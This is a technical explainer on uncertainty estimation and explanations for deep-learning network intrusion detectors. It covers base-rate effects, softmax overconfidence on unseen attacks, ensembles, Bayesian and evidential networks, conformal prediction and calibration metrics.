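# Uncertainty estimates and explanations in deep-learning intrusion detection

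## Why is a neural intrusion detector's score not enough?

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that inspects network traffic or activity on a computer and raises an alert when it finds what looks like an attack. The alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews them and decides which to investigate. Many recent systems use neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to separate benign traffic from malicious. These detectors usually return a label and a score between 0 and 1. Researchers try to supplement the score with uncertainty estimates, which measure how far an analyst can rely on a particular output, and explanations, which identify the properties of the traffic that produced it.

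### From packets to an alert

Suppose an outside machine connects to a company's remote-login server, tries a password and disconnects. The two machines have exchanged perhaps a few dozen packets. A program such as CICFlowMeter summarizes this exchange, called a flow, as a row of features, including its duration, the number of packets in each direction, the gaps between packets and the bytes sent per second. The row omits everything the packets carried, including the password.

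The row then needs some preparation. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, dropped the addresses, ports and timestamps, which might let a model memorise who attacked and when. That left 82 numeric features, which Zaro put on a logarithmic scale and standardised for the neural models. Inside the network, each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer yields one raw score per class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

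p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The softmax converts raw scores of 1.0 for benign, 0.5 for denial of service and 4.0 for password guessing into 0.046, 0.028 and 0.926. The detector sends an alert if the score for attack exceeds a cut-off. Zaro used detectors with only two classes, benign and attack, and set the cut-off so that 99% of benign flows in a validation set scored below it. In the example above, the analyst would see two addresses, a time, the words "password guessing" and the figure 0.93.

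### Signatures, classifiers and autoencoders

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes signature detection, which searches for traces of behaviour defined in advance as undesirable, from anomaly detection, which treats everything unusual as suspect. A supervised classifier like the one above falls somewhere in between. Nobody writes its rules by hand, but it learns only from attacks that people have already collected and labelled, so some authors count it as signature-based.

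Neural anomaly detection commonly uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a flow's feature row through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. The network is trained only on benign flows, so it learns to reconstruct those well. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original row and the reconstructed one. A large error suggests an unfamiliar kind of traffic.

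Reviews usually present the choice between signature methods and anomaly detection as a trade-off. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, describes signature methods as precise on known attacks but useless against novel ones, and anomaly detection as able to catch novel attacks but with more false alarms. Limiting those false alarms can cancel the advantage of anomaly detection. When Zaro held an autoencoder to false alarms on 1% of benign flows, it caught on average only 4.6% of the flows in six attack families that were absent from its training data. Benign traffic includes many unusual flows, and an attack has to look more unusual than nearly all of them to trigger an alarm.

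Most experiments in the field use public benchmarks, two of which are especially common. UNSW-NB15, released by researchers at the University of New South Wales in 2015, combines benign traffic with nine families of simulated attacks. CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, holds five days of traffic from a test network, with staged denial of service, port scans, password guessing and other attacks. Later researchers found systematic errors in how CIC-IDS2017 assembled and labelled its flows. Even in a corrected release of about 2.1 million usable rows, Zaro found 384,746 extra copies of other rows. Anyone who splits such data at random without removing the copies will test the detector partly on flows it saw in training.

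### Rare attacks and false alarms

Take a network that produces 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of malicious flows and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of benign ones. It catches 99 of the attacks. It also raises an alert on 0.1% of the other 999,900 flows, which makes about 1,000 false alerts. The SOC receives roughly 1,099 alerts, and about 9% of them are real. In general, with D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

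P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × D / [P(attack) × D + P(benign) × F]

Because P(benign) is so close to 1, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, F. Catching all 100 attacks would raise that share only from 9.0% to 9.1%, whereas cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 50%. At the 1% false-alarm rate in Zaro's experiments, about one alert in a hundred would be real.

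Axelsson made this argument with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions of ten records each. Even if the detector missed nothing, the false-alarm rate had to fall to 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms were genuine. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% were genuine, and he expected the person on duty to stop paying attention long before the share fell that low. His attack rate was an assumption, and so is the figure of 100 malicious flows in a million. This assumption matters because doubling the figure to 200 a day would raise the share of real alerts in the example from 9% to about 17%.

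Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts would be needed to examine a detector's alerts, assuming each analyst can examine 12 an hour. At that rate, the 1,099 alerts above would take about 92 hours, so a single tool would need eleven to twelve analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. In Erbacher's own example, 2.5 terabytes of traffic arrive each day and 0.37% of packets trigger false alarms, which would require about 37,000 analysts on duty at any time. Counting packets inflates this number, and he acknowledges that the problem is milder when data is grouped into sessions.

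The usual performance figures can hide all this. The detector in the example labels 99.90% of flows correctly, but a program that never raises an alert would label 99.99% correctly. Erbacher therefore rejects accuracy as a measure for intrusion detection. He also found papers that define "false alarm rate" in incompatible ways, some as the share of benign flows that trigger an alert and others as the share of alerts that are false. The example detector's false-alarm rate is 0.1% by the first definition and 91% by the second.

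Attacks are rare in live traffic, so a detector trained on balanced data can greatly overstate the chance that a flow is malicious. Suppose a network learns from equal numbers of benign and malicious flows and is well calibrated on that mixture, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among the flows it scores at 0.98, the odds of an attack are 49 to 1. In live traffic with one malicious flow in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the same evidence multiplies them by 49, giving 49 to 9,999, or about one chance in 200. Correcting for this requires knowing the true attack rate, so an analyst can't do it from the score alone.

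### Attacks missing from the training data

A flow from a new attack family is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning traffic unlike the training data. The softmax outputs must add up to 1 over the classes in the training set, which leaves no probability for "none of these", so the detector has to score a new kind of attack as some mixture of the known classes. An even mixture would serve as a warning, but ordinary training doesn't encourage one, since it only rewards correct answers on the training flows.

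The formula also uses only the differences between raw scores, so scores of −6, −6.5 and −3 give the same 0.926 as the 1.0, 0.5 and 4.0 above. A network that responds weakly to every class can therefore produce the same confidence as one that responds strongly to a single class.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence can become extreme. Their theorem concerns networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw scores are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. Now multiply an input x by an ever larger number α. Beyond some point αx stays in one region for good, and there the gap between the scores of classes k and j is

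α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k and v_j are rows of V. The gap grows in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two rows of V are identical. Dividing all raw scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays it. A rule that rejects low-confidence outputs fails as well, because the confidence is high.

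It is less certain how much of this applies to network traffic, because the theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Byte counts have no fixed maximum, but on a logarithmic scale even a thousandfold increase is a moderate step, so real flows may never get far enough from the training data to show the effect. The standard design can also be fixed. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably built extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

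However, a new attack need not be far from the training data. It may resemble benign traffic in the features that the network has learned to use. Zaro tested this by removing one attack family at a time from the training set and retraining two neural detectors, a convolutional network and a transformer. Both caught 99.9% of attack flows from families they had seen, but on average they caught only 25.8% and 22.8%, respectively, from the missing family. When the missing family was password guessing, they caught 0.0% and 2.3%. Only distributed denial of service was always caught, plausibly because ordinary denial of service was still in the training data.

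Every missed flow scored below a cut-off that 1% of benign flows exceed, so an operator relying on the score would have had no reason to inspect it. This evidence comes from one preprint by one author, and some results vary widely between runs: the transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The 99.9% is also an upper bound, since flows from the same attack session appear in both training and test data. But the gap remained when the data were split by time and when a second dataset was used. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did considerably better on the missing families (76.2%), so the severity of the weakness depends on the type of model.

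Detection rates show that the scores were too low to trigger an alert, but they don't measure how confident the networks were. *FLINT* (2026) tested confidence directly on a related problem, recognising types of neural network from traces of 5G radio signals. A softmax cut-off chosen to retain about 90% of familiar inputs flagged only 11.1% of unfamiliar ones. Some detectors give unfamiliar inputs a separate label. The classifier in *A Novel Open Set Energy-based Flow Classifier for Network Intrusion Detection* (2021) marks flows that fit no known class as "Suspicious", while a decision tree in the same experiment classified new attacks as benign.

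### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers distinguish two reasons a detector may be wrong about a flow. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or class overlap in the data, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, Zaro's cleaning of CIC-IDS2017 turned up 28 flows, 14 benign and 14 from port scans, whose feature rows also occurred under a conflicting label. No classifier can get both labels right from the same row, but information about what else the same machine was doing might help.

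Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. For example, Zaro withheld password-guessing attacks from the training set. With 4,853 of these flows back in, the same networks caught about 99.9% of attack flows overall.

A softmax score does not distinguish a flow that is ambiguous because classes overlap from one that is unfamiliar because it differs from the training data. A score near 0.5 may come from either, and an unfamiliar flow may just as well score 0.02 or 0.99. The distinction matters because an ambiguous flow requires another source of evidence, while an unfamiliar one requires an expert to label it and, in time, a retrained model. Some methods estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately, mostly by comparing several models or measuring distance from the training data.

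### What an analyst needs to know

An analyst who sees the alert for password guessing at 0.93 needs to know how certain the detector's classification is and why it raised the alert. Uncertainty estimates address the first question. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes using them to flag likely errors and unknown attacks, and to help analysts tell confident classifications from uncertain ones. The second question is usually answered with an attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output.

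An analyst needs both an explanation of the score and an estimate of its uncertainty, because neither can replace the other. Suppose a detector gives a connection a score of 0.93, and the attribution credits the short duration and small packets. A backup script that keeps trying to log in with an expired password might produce exactly the same attribution. The attribution describes how the network got from the features to 0.93, and every input has one, including inputs for which training gave the network no basis for a score. A warning of high uncertainty tells the analyst to be careful, but it doesn't show where to look.

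A detector's output can be explained in more than one way. *CADE* (2021), a system for finding inputs that have drifted away from the training data, distinguishes explaining why an input falls on one side of the decision boundary from explaining what makes it unlike earlier examples. In case studies on Android malware and network intrusions, it found the second kind of explanation much more effective for drifted inputs.

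*Intrusion Detection under Incomplete Information* (2026), a survey that has not passed peer review, rightly argues that having an explanation establishes neither its fidelity to the model nor its usefulness to analysts. The literature nevertheless often calls a detector "trustworthy" once it comes with explanations. The word is more useful if detectors can be tested against it. We can call a detector trustworthy to the degree that its uncertainty estimates flag its errors, its explanations reflect what the model actually uses (faithfulness), and people accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance).

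Researchers can test whether uncertainty estimates flag errors by ranking a detector's outputs on recorded traffic by uncertainty and checking whether the mistakes are concentrated among the most uncertain. They can test whether an explanation is faithful by altering the features it identifies as important and checking whether the output changes. Analysts' reliance on alerts is harder to test, because it requires analysts, a mixture of correct and incorrect alerts, and a record of which ones the analysts accept. Success on one test does not guarantee success on another. For example, a perfectly faithful explanation may show that the network depends on a quirk of one laboratory's recording equipment, but an analyst who does not recognise the quirk may still accept the alert.

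## How can a neural detector estimate its own uncertainty?

The simplest estimate of the detector's confidence is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the class probabilities it already produces. For the password-guessing alert in the earlier example, this is 0.926. Computing it takes one forward pass, a single run of the flow's features through the network. This score can also be high for unfamiliar flows, so other methods rescale it, compare several networks, train one network to output a second quantity, or check the detector against recent labelled traffic.

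### Rescaling the score

Temperature scaling corrects a network that is generally too confident. It divides every raw score by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

After training, the developer picks the value of T that gives the highest probability to the true labels of a validation set. With T = 2, the 0.926 above becomes 0.716. The network's weights stay the same, and so does the class with the highest score. Detection requires one extra division per class.

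Temperature scaling divides every flow's raw scores by the same T, so it can't single out unfamiliar flows. In a detector with two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap between the two raw scores, and dividing all the gaps by the same number leaves the flows in the same order. A new attack that ranked among the most confident "benign" outputs before scaling still ranks there afterwards. The best T also depends on the validation traffic, so it may be wrong for later traffic.

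An energy score uses information that the softmax discards, namely the overall size of the raw scores. Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, included one in a comparison of detectors. Its formula is

E = −T log[exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

and high values suggest an unfamiliar input. Raw scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 4.0 produce the same softmax output as −6, −6.5 and −3, but at T = 1 their energies are −4.08 and 2.92. The energy score works on a network that is already trained and still takes one pass. But ordinary training does nothing to guarantee that unfamiliar flows get low raw scores, so a new attack can have low energy too.

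### Comparing several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each flow goes through all M networks, and the detector averages their probabilities:

p̄_k = (p_1k + … + p_Mk) / M

One way to estimate a detector's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks from different starting points and compare their predictions. The networks should agree on inputs where the training data determine the answer. They may disagree on other inputs, which is a sign that the prediction is uncertain. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage.

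Disagreement between networks gives no warning when they all make the same mistake. In Zaro's experiments, the five transformer runs differed sharply on unseen botnet flows, so an ensemble of them would probably have shown disagreement. But the convolutional network in the same experiments missed practically all unseen password guessing in every run, so averaging more such networks would probably not have helped.

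Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs each flow through the network perhaps 30 times with different units missing, and treats the 30 outputs as an ensemble. It requires no extra training or storage if the network already uses dropout, but it multiplies the computation at detection time by 30.

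The weakness of Monte Carlo dropout is that the developer partly decides how much disagreement there will be. Take a single connection that multiplies an input x by a weight w. Suppose dropout removes it with probability r and, when it survives, scales it up to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the result is

w²x² · r/(1 − r)

At r = 0.2, the standard deviation is half the size of wx. The formula does not include the number of training flows, so more data can reduce the spread only by changing the weights. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the model learns, but a fixed dropout rate does not ensure this.

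For flow records, the computation needed for repeated passes may be modest, though papers often cite it as the main objection to these methods. The basic network in Talpini and colleagues' comparison has two hidden layers of 64 units, so each pass takes roughly 7,000 multiplications. A computer network with a million flows a day produces about 12 a second. Running 30 passes on each flow would take about 2.5 million multiplications a second, a light load for any modern processor. Detectors that examine every packet or monitor much busier links have less spare capacity for repeated passes.

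### Splitting the uncertainty in two

With several sets of probabilities for the same flow, we can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The usual measure of total uncertainty is entropy:

H[p] = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it reaches 1 bit when two classes have probability 0.5 each. To split the entropy of the averaged output, write out the average once:

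H[p̄] = −Σ_k p̄_k log₂ p̄_k = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂ p̄_k

Then replace log₂ p̄_k with log₂ p_mk − log₂(p_mk/p̄_k), which is the same number:

H[p̄] = (1/M) Σ_m H[p_m] + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂(p_mk/p̄_k)

The first term is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information, which represents epistemic uncertainty. It measures how far the networks' outputs lie from their average and is zero only when all the outputs are identical.

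Suppose four networks estimate the probability that a flow is an attack. If all four give 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If they give 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the average and the total entropy stay the same, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information. Splitting the total entropy this way shows that the networks disagree in the second case, which the average score alone does not.

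The quantity is called "mutual information" because it is also how much we would expect to learn about which network is right if we were told the flow's true label. Talpini and colleagues therefore also used it to choose which flows an expert should label next. When all four networks give 0.5, we would learn little about which one is right by labeling the flow.

Splitting total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts depends on the networks being a fair sample of the models that the data allow. If all four networks give a new attack a probability of 0.01, total entropy is 0.08 bits and mutual information is 0, so both measures indicate that the flow is safe. All four may also give 0.5 because they have seen too little data to do better. The formula would count that uncertainty as aleatoric, even though more data would reduce it. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential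 Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) also cites work questioning whether total uncertainty is the sum of these two parts.

### Bayesian networks

Bayesian neural networks provide a more principled way of choosing the sample. Ordinary training finds one set of weights w. A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, given the training data D:

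p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

Here p(w), the prior, describes which weights were plausible before training, and p(D | w) measures how well the weights fit the data. The distribution p(w | D) is called the posterior. To classify a flow, the detector averages over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

No one can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so the detector approximates it by drawing M sets of weights, running the flow through the network once with each, and averaging the outputs. The entropy split then works as it does for an ensemble. The methods differ in how they draw the weights.

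Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. Training adjusts the means and spreads of these distributions to maximise

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior and penalises that difference. The trained network stores two numbers per weight instead of one. Because q treats the weights as independent, it can't represent weights that have to change together, and it tends to cover only one of the many solutions that fit the data. Both faults usually make the estimated uncertainty too small.

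Talpini and colleagues note that simple Bayesian networks can also be overconfident far from the training data, and they added a correction. Their detector measures the distance d between a flow's representation in the last hidden layer and the centre of the training data, allowing for the natural spread of the features. It leaves the uncertainty alone up to a threshold d̃, within which 99.5% of validation flows fall. Beyond that it adds

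δ = 2ε[σ(d/d̃ − 1) − ½]

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and ε is the highest possible entropy. With seven known classes, ε is 2.81 bits, so a flow at twice the threshold distance gains 1.30 bits, unless this would push its total above ε. The added uncertainty comes from a rule that the researchers chose, and not from the posterior. It also misses any attack that the hidden layer places close to familiar traffic.

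Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, another method in their comparison, fits a normal distribution to each class using only the hidden layer, and treats a low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. It uses the entropy of the softmax output as the aleatoric part. The method needs only one pass through the network. It fails when the network maps unfamiliar flows to the same region as familiar ones, a problem known as feature collapse.

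Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights from the posterior without assuming that it has a simple shape. Wong, Berenbeim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Quantified, Robust Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, used it for detectors that read the first 1,500 bytes of each packet's contents. The method treats the current weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is U(w) = −log[p(D | w) p(w)], so that probable weights lie in the valleys. It repeats the following steps:

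1. Give the ball a random momentum v. Its total energy is H = U(w) + ½v·v, if we take its mass to be 1.
2. Simulate its motion in small steps. Each step updates the momentum halfway using the slope of U, moves the weights, and then completes the momentum update.
3. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), and otherwise keep the old ones. Real motion would conserve energy, so this corrects the errors of the simulation.

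The early draws of the network's weights still depend on the starting weights, so the developer discards them. Each small step requires the gradient of the loss over the training data, which makes training slow, and every draw kept adds a forward pass at detection time. If the draws all come from one region of plausible weights, they are too similar and the uncertainty estimate is again too low.

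For each draw, Wong and colleagues recorded the gap between the two most probable classes. They used a statistical test to compare a packet's gaps with those of correctly classified packets. A packet counted as out-of-distribution if its gaps didn't match, or if they matched the pattern of several classes. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian models required a lot of computation, but they don't state how many draws they kept. That number determines the amount of computation and also affects the test, because more draws make smaller differences statistically significant.

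### Bayesian autoencoders

An autoencoder trained on benign traffic has no class probabilities to average. Its reconstruction error measures how unusual a flow looks, which is different from how reliable the resulting verdict is. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, separated the two. They drew M sets of weights for an autoencoder, by methods such as Monte Carlo dropout and ensembling, and computed the reconstruction error under each. They then converted each error into an "anomaly probability" p_m. In one version, p_m is the share of training examples with an equal or smaller error. The variance of the final yes-or-no verdict splits neatly:

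p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

The aleatoric part is the average of p_m(1 − p_m) across the autoencoders, and the epistemic part is the variance of p_m. Yong and Brintrup multiply both by 4 so that the total runs from 0 to 1. If four autoencoders all give 0.5, the aleatoric uncertainty is 1 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If they give 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.04 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.96. A single ordinary autoencoder has only one p_m, so its epistemic uncertainty is always zero, however unusual the flow is.

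Converting errors to probabilities is the weak point for intrusion detection. Half of benign training flows have an error above the median, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the plain percentile would flag about half of benign traffic. Yong and Brintrup also tried a rescaling that sets p_m to zero for errors up to the training average, which improved their uncertainty estimates. But if, for example, the average lies at the 60th percentile, every error above the 80th percentile still gets a value over 0.5, and the detector flags a fifth of benign flows.

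An operator would have to raise the cut-off to something like 0.99, and the uncertainty would then not peak near the cut-off. A flow scored at 0.985 is a borderline case for that operator, yet its total uncertainty is only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yong and Brintrup tested the method on general outlier benchmarks and manufacturing data, where anomalies are usually less rare than attacks in live traffic.

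### Evidential networks

Evidential deep learning aims to provide epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes in place of probabilities. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, describe the standard scheme:

α_k = e_k + 1, S = α₁ + … + α_K, p̂_k = α_k/S, u = K/S

The numbers α_k define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. The larger the total S, the more tightly this distribution concentrates around p̂. The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

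A detector might have classes for benign traffic, denial of service and password guessing. Evidence of 2, 1 and 37 for these classes, in that order, gives password guessing a probability of 38/43, or 0.88, with u = 0.07. Evidence of 20, 0 and 20 gives benign traffic and password guessing a probability of 0.49 each. The evidence now conflicts, but u is still 0.07 because the total is the same. An unfamiliar flow should produce almost no evidence. With 0.1 for each class, u is 0.91.

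Training minimises the expected squared difference between the true label y and the class probabilities, which works out as

Σ_k (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ_k p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/(S + 1)

plus λ times a KL divergence that pulls the Dirichlet distribution towards a flat one. The developer chooses λ. This pull is essential, because the second sum gets smaller as S grows, so without it the network can always reduce its loss by claiming more evidence. Jürgens and colleagues proved that a distribution concentrated on a single point, with no epistemic uncertainty left, is then an optimal solution. The pull prevents this, but it also gives λ a large say in how much uncertainty the network reports.

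Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what that means. They showed that many evidential methods amount to fitting a fixed target. For the versions that score the network on the logarithm of the true class's probability, the target for a flow x is

α_k = 1 + (1/λ) · P(class k | x)

so S = K + 1/λ. With three classes and λ = 0.01, u comes to 3/103, or 0.03. With λ = 0.1 it comes to 3/13, or 0.23. The amount of training data appears nowhere. A perfectly trained network would report the same u for familiar traffic after a thousand flows or a billion, although epistemic uncertainty should fall towards zero as data accumulate. The squared-error version has no such simple formula, but its target is just as fixed. Shen and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments, where accuracy rose with the size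 of the training set while the "epistemic" output hardly moved.

Jürgens and colleagues measured the uncertainty that an evidential network ought to report. They created a simple two-class problem, drew 100 training sets and trained an ordinary network on each. The spread of the 100 predictions shows how much a prediction depends on the particular training data. Evidential networks of the same design gave clearly different spreads, especially in regions without training data, and changing λ did not remove the mismatch. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data.

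Neither group denies that the outputs can be useful. Finding unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking them, and a network can rank inputs correctly even if the absolute values of its scores are meaningless. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks are really energy-based detectors of unfamiliar inputs, with the total S serving as the energy score. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, takes a similar view, accepting the theoretical criticism but keeping the method as a practical heuristic.

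Tang and colleagues' paper is the most recent attempt to give the method a sounder basis. They treat each input's class probabilities as unknown and derive the training objective by variational inference. Given a flat prior, the rule α_k = e_k + 1, which earlier work had assumed, then follows from Bayes' theorem. The original penalty ignored evidence for the true class, which could grow without limit, but the new penalty covers every class. They also cap the evidence by computing it from the angle between the input's representation and a learned example of each class, so the size of a representation alone can't increase the evidence.

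The changes help in the reported tests, all of which use images. One measure is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. For networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, then shown house numbers, the original method scored 80.4% and the new one 93.6%. For networks trained on blood cells, then shown abdominal scans, the new method scored 77.5%, while the original scored 15.3%, meaning it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images.

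These results address a different complaint from the one Shen and Jürgens raised. Tang and colleagues cite neither paper, and their objective is still a squared error plus a weighted KL divergence from a flat Dirichlet distribution, a form that Shen and colleagues' theorem covers. The derivation is Bayesian about each input's class probabilities, but it still settles on one set of weights, and uncertainty about the weights is the part that more data should reduce. Until someone shows that u falls as the training set grows, an analyst should treat u as a ranking, not as a measure of ignorance.

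Shen and colleagues instead propose training many networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their outputs. This makes the uncertainty estimate depend on the amount of data again and keeps detection to a single pass, but it requires much more training.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any detector and replaces its single label with a set of labels. Its guarantee holds even if the detector's probabilities are badly wrong. The developer takes n labelled flows that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and computes a score for each:

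s = 1 − (the probability that the detector gave to the true label)

A high score means the detector did badly on that flow. To include the true label 90% of the time, the developer sorts the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration flows, that is the 90th score. For a new flow, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below this threshold.

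Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.60, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.40. A flow with 0.93 for password guessing gets only that label. A flow with 0.52 for benign, 0.45 for password guessing and 0.03 for denial of service gets the first two labels. A flow with 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 gets an empty set. An ambiguous set can be a reason to refer the flow to a person. Detection takes one pass through the network plus one comparison per label.

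The guarantee follows from ranking the new flow's score for its true label among the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 flows are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set includes the true label exactly when the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%, ignoring ties.

This 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. If flows are independent, the true coverage varies from one set of 99 flows to another with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The 90% is also an average over all traffic, which is a serious limitation when attacks are rare, because a detector that always returned the set {benign} would far exceed 90% coverage and miss every attack.

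Developers can get a separate guarantee for attacks by calibrating on attacks alone. A 90% guarantee then requires at least nine labelled attacks, and a 99% guarantee at least 99, because with fewer the rank needed to set the threshold exceeds the number of examples. The guarantee holds on average across the attack families in the calibration set and doesn't cover families missing from it.

Exchangeability is also hard to justify on a live network, because traffic drifts as people install new software and change their habits. If a new application grows to a fifth of all flows, and the prediction sets include the true label for only half of those flows, overall coverage falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. The developer can recalibrate on recent flows, but only if those flows are labeled.

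An attacker can deliberately break the assumption by adjusting malicious traffic until the detector gives "attack" a probability below 0.40. The prediction sets for those flows then all leave out the true label. The calibration flows include no such traffic, so the threshold doesn't change. The theorem therefore no longer applies to these malicious flows, which are the traffic that matters most.

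### The methods compared

In the table, M is the number of networks, random passes or sets of weights that the developer chooses to use.

| Method | Uncertainty captured | Forward passes per flow | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Mainly aleatoric | 1 | Low confidence accompanies errors |
| Temperature scaling | Mainly aleatoric, on a corrected scale | 1 | Live traffic resembles the validation set |
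| Energy score | Unfamiliarity, as a ranking | 1 | Unfamiliar flows get low raw scores |
| Deep ensemble | Both | M | Networks disagree where data are lacking |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Both | M | The dropout rate produces a realistic spread |
| Variational Bayesian network | Both | M | A simple distribution resembles the posterior |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Both | M | The draws have explored the whole posterior |
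| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | Both, by separate measures | 1 | The hidden layer keeps unfamiliar flows apart |
| Bayesian autoencoder | Both | M | Error percentiles can stand in for probabilities |
| Evidential network | Both in name; the epistemic part is a ranking | 1 | The penalty weight λ suits the task |
| Conformal prediction | No split; controls how often the set omits the true label | 1, or as many as the detector needs | Calibration flows and new flows are exchangeable |

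## How well do uncertainty estimates work on network traffic?

Each of these methods depends on an assumption that may not hold for live traffic, so only tests on traffic can show whether the method helps. Researchers have tested whether the methods can flag the detector's errors on familiar kinds of attack, flag attack families that are absent from the training data, and keep probabilities accurate as traffic changes. Papers often present success at one of these as evidence that the uncertainty estimates are reliable in general, even though a network that is rightly uncertain about borderline port scans may still label a new kind of attack "benign" with high confidence.

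### What the usual measures hide

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The researcher sorts the test flows into bins by the confidence of the predicted label, often ten bins, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of flows in bin b, n is the total number of flows, acc(b) is the share of flows in the bin that the detector labelled correctly, and conf(b) is their average confidence. If one bin has 900 flows with an average confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.98, and another has 100 flows with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.60, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.024. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 0.15 in this example.

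ECE weights each bin by its size, so benign traffic dominates it. The earlier network has a million flows a day and 1,099 alerts, of which 9% are real. If every alert has a confidence of 0.93 and the detector is perfectly calibrated on all other flows, the confidence of the alerts is off by 84 percentage points. The ECE is still only 0.0009, because alerts make up 0.1% of the traffic. A program that labels every flow benign with a confidence of 0.9999 would have an ECE of zero on this network. Calculating the error for alerts alone, or for each class, would expose both problems.

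The usual measure of how well a detector recognises unknown traffic is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Tang and colleagues also reported for images. The curve plots the share of unknown flows that the detector catches against the share of known flows that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off changes. The area is the chance that a random unknown input gets a higher uncertainty than a random known one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

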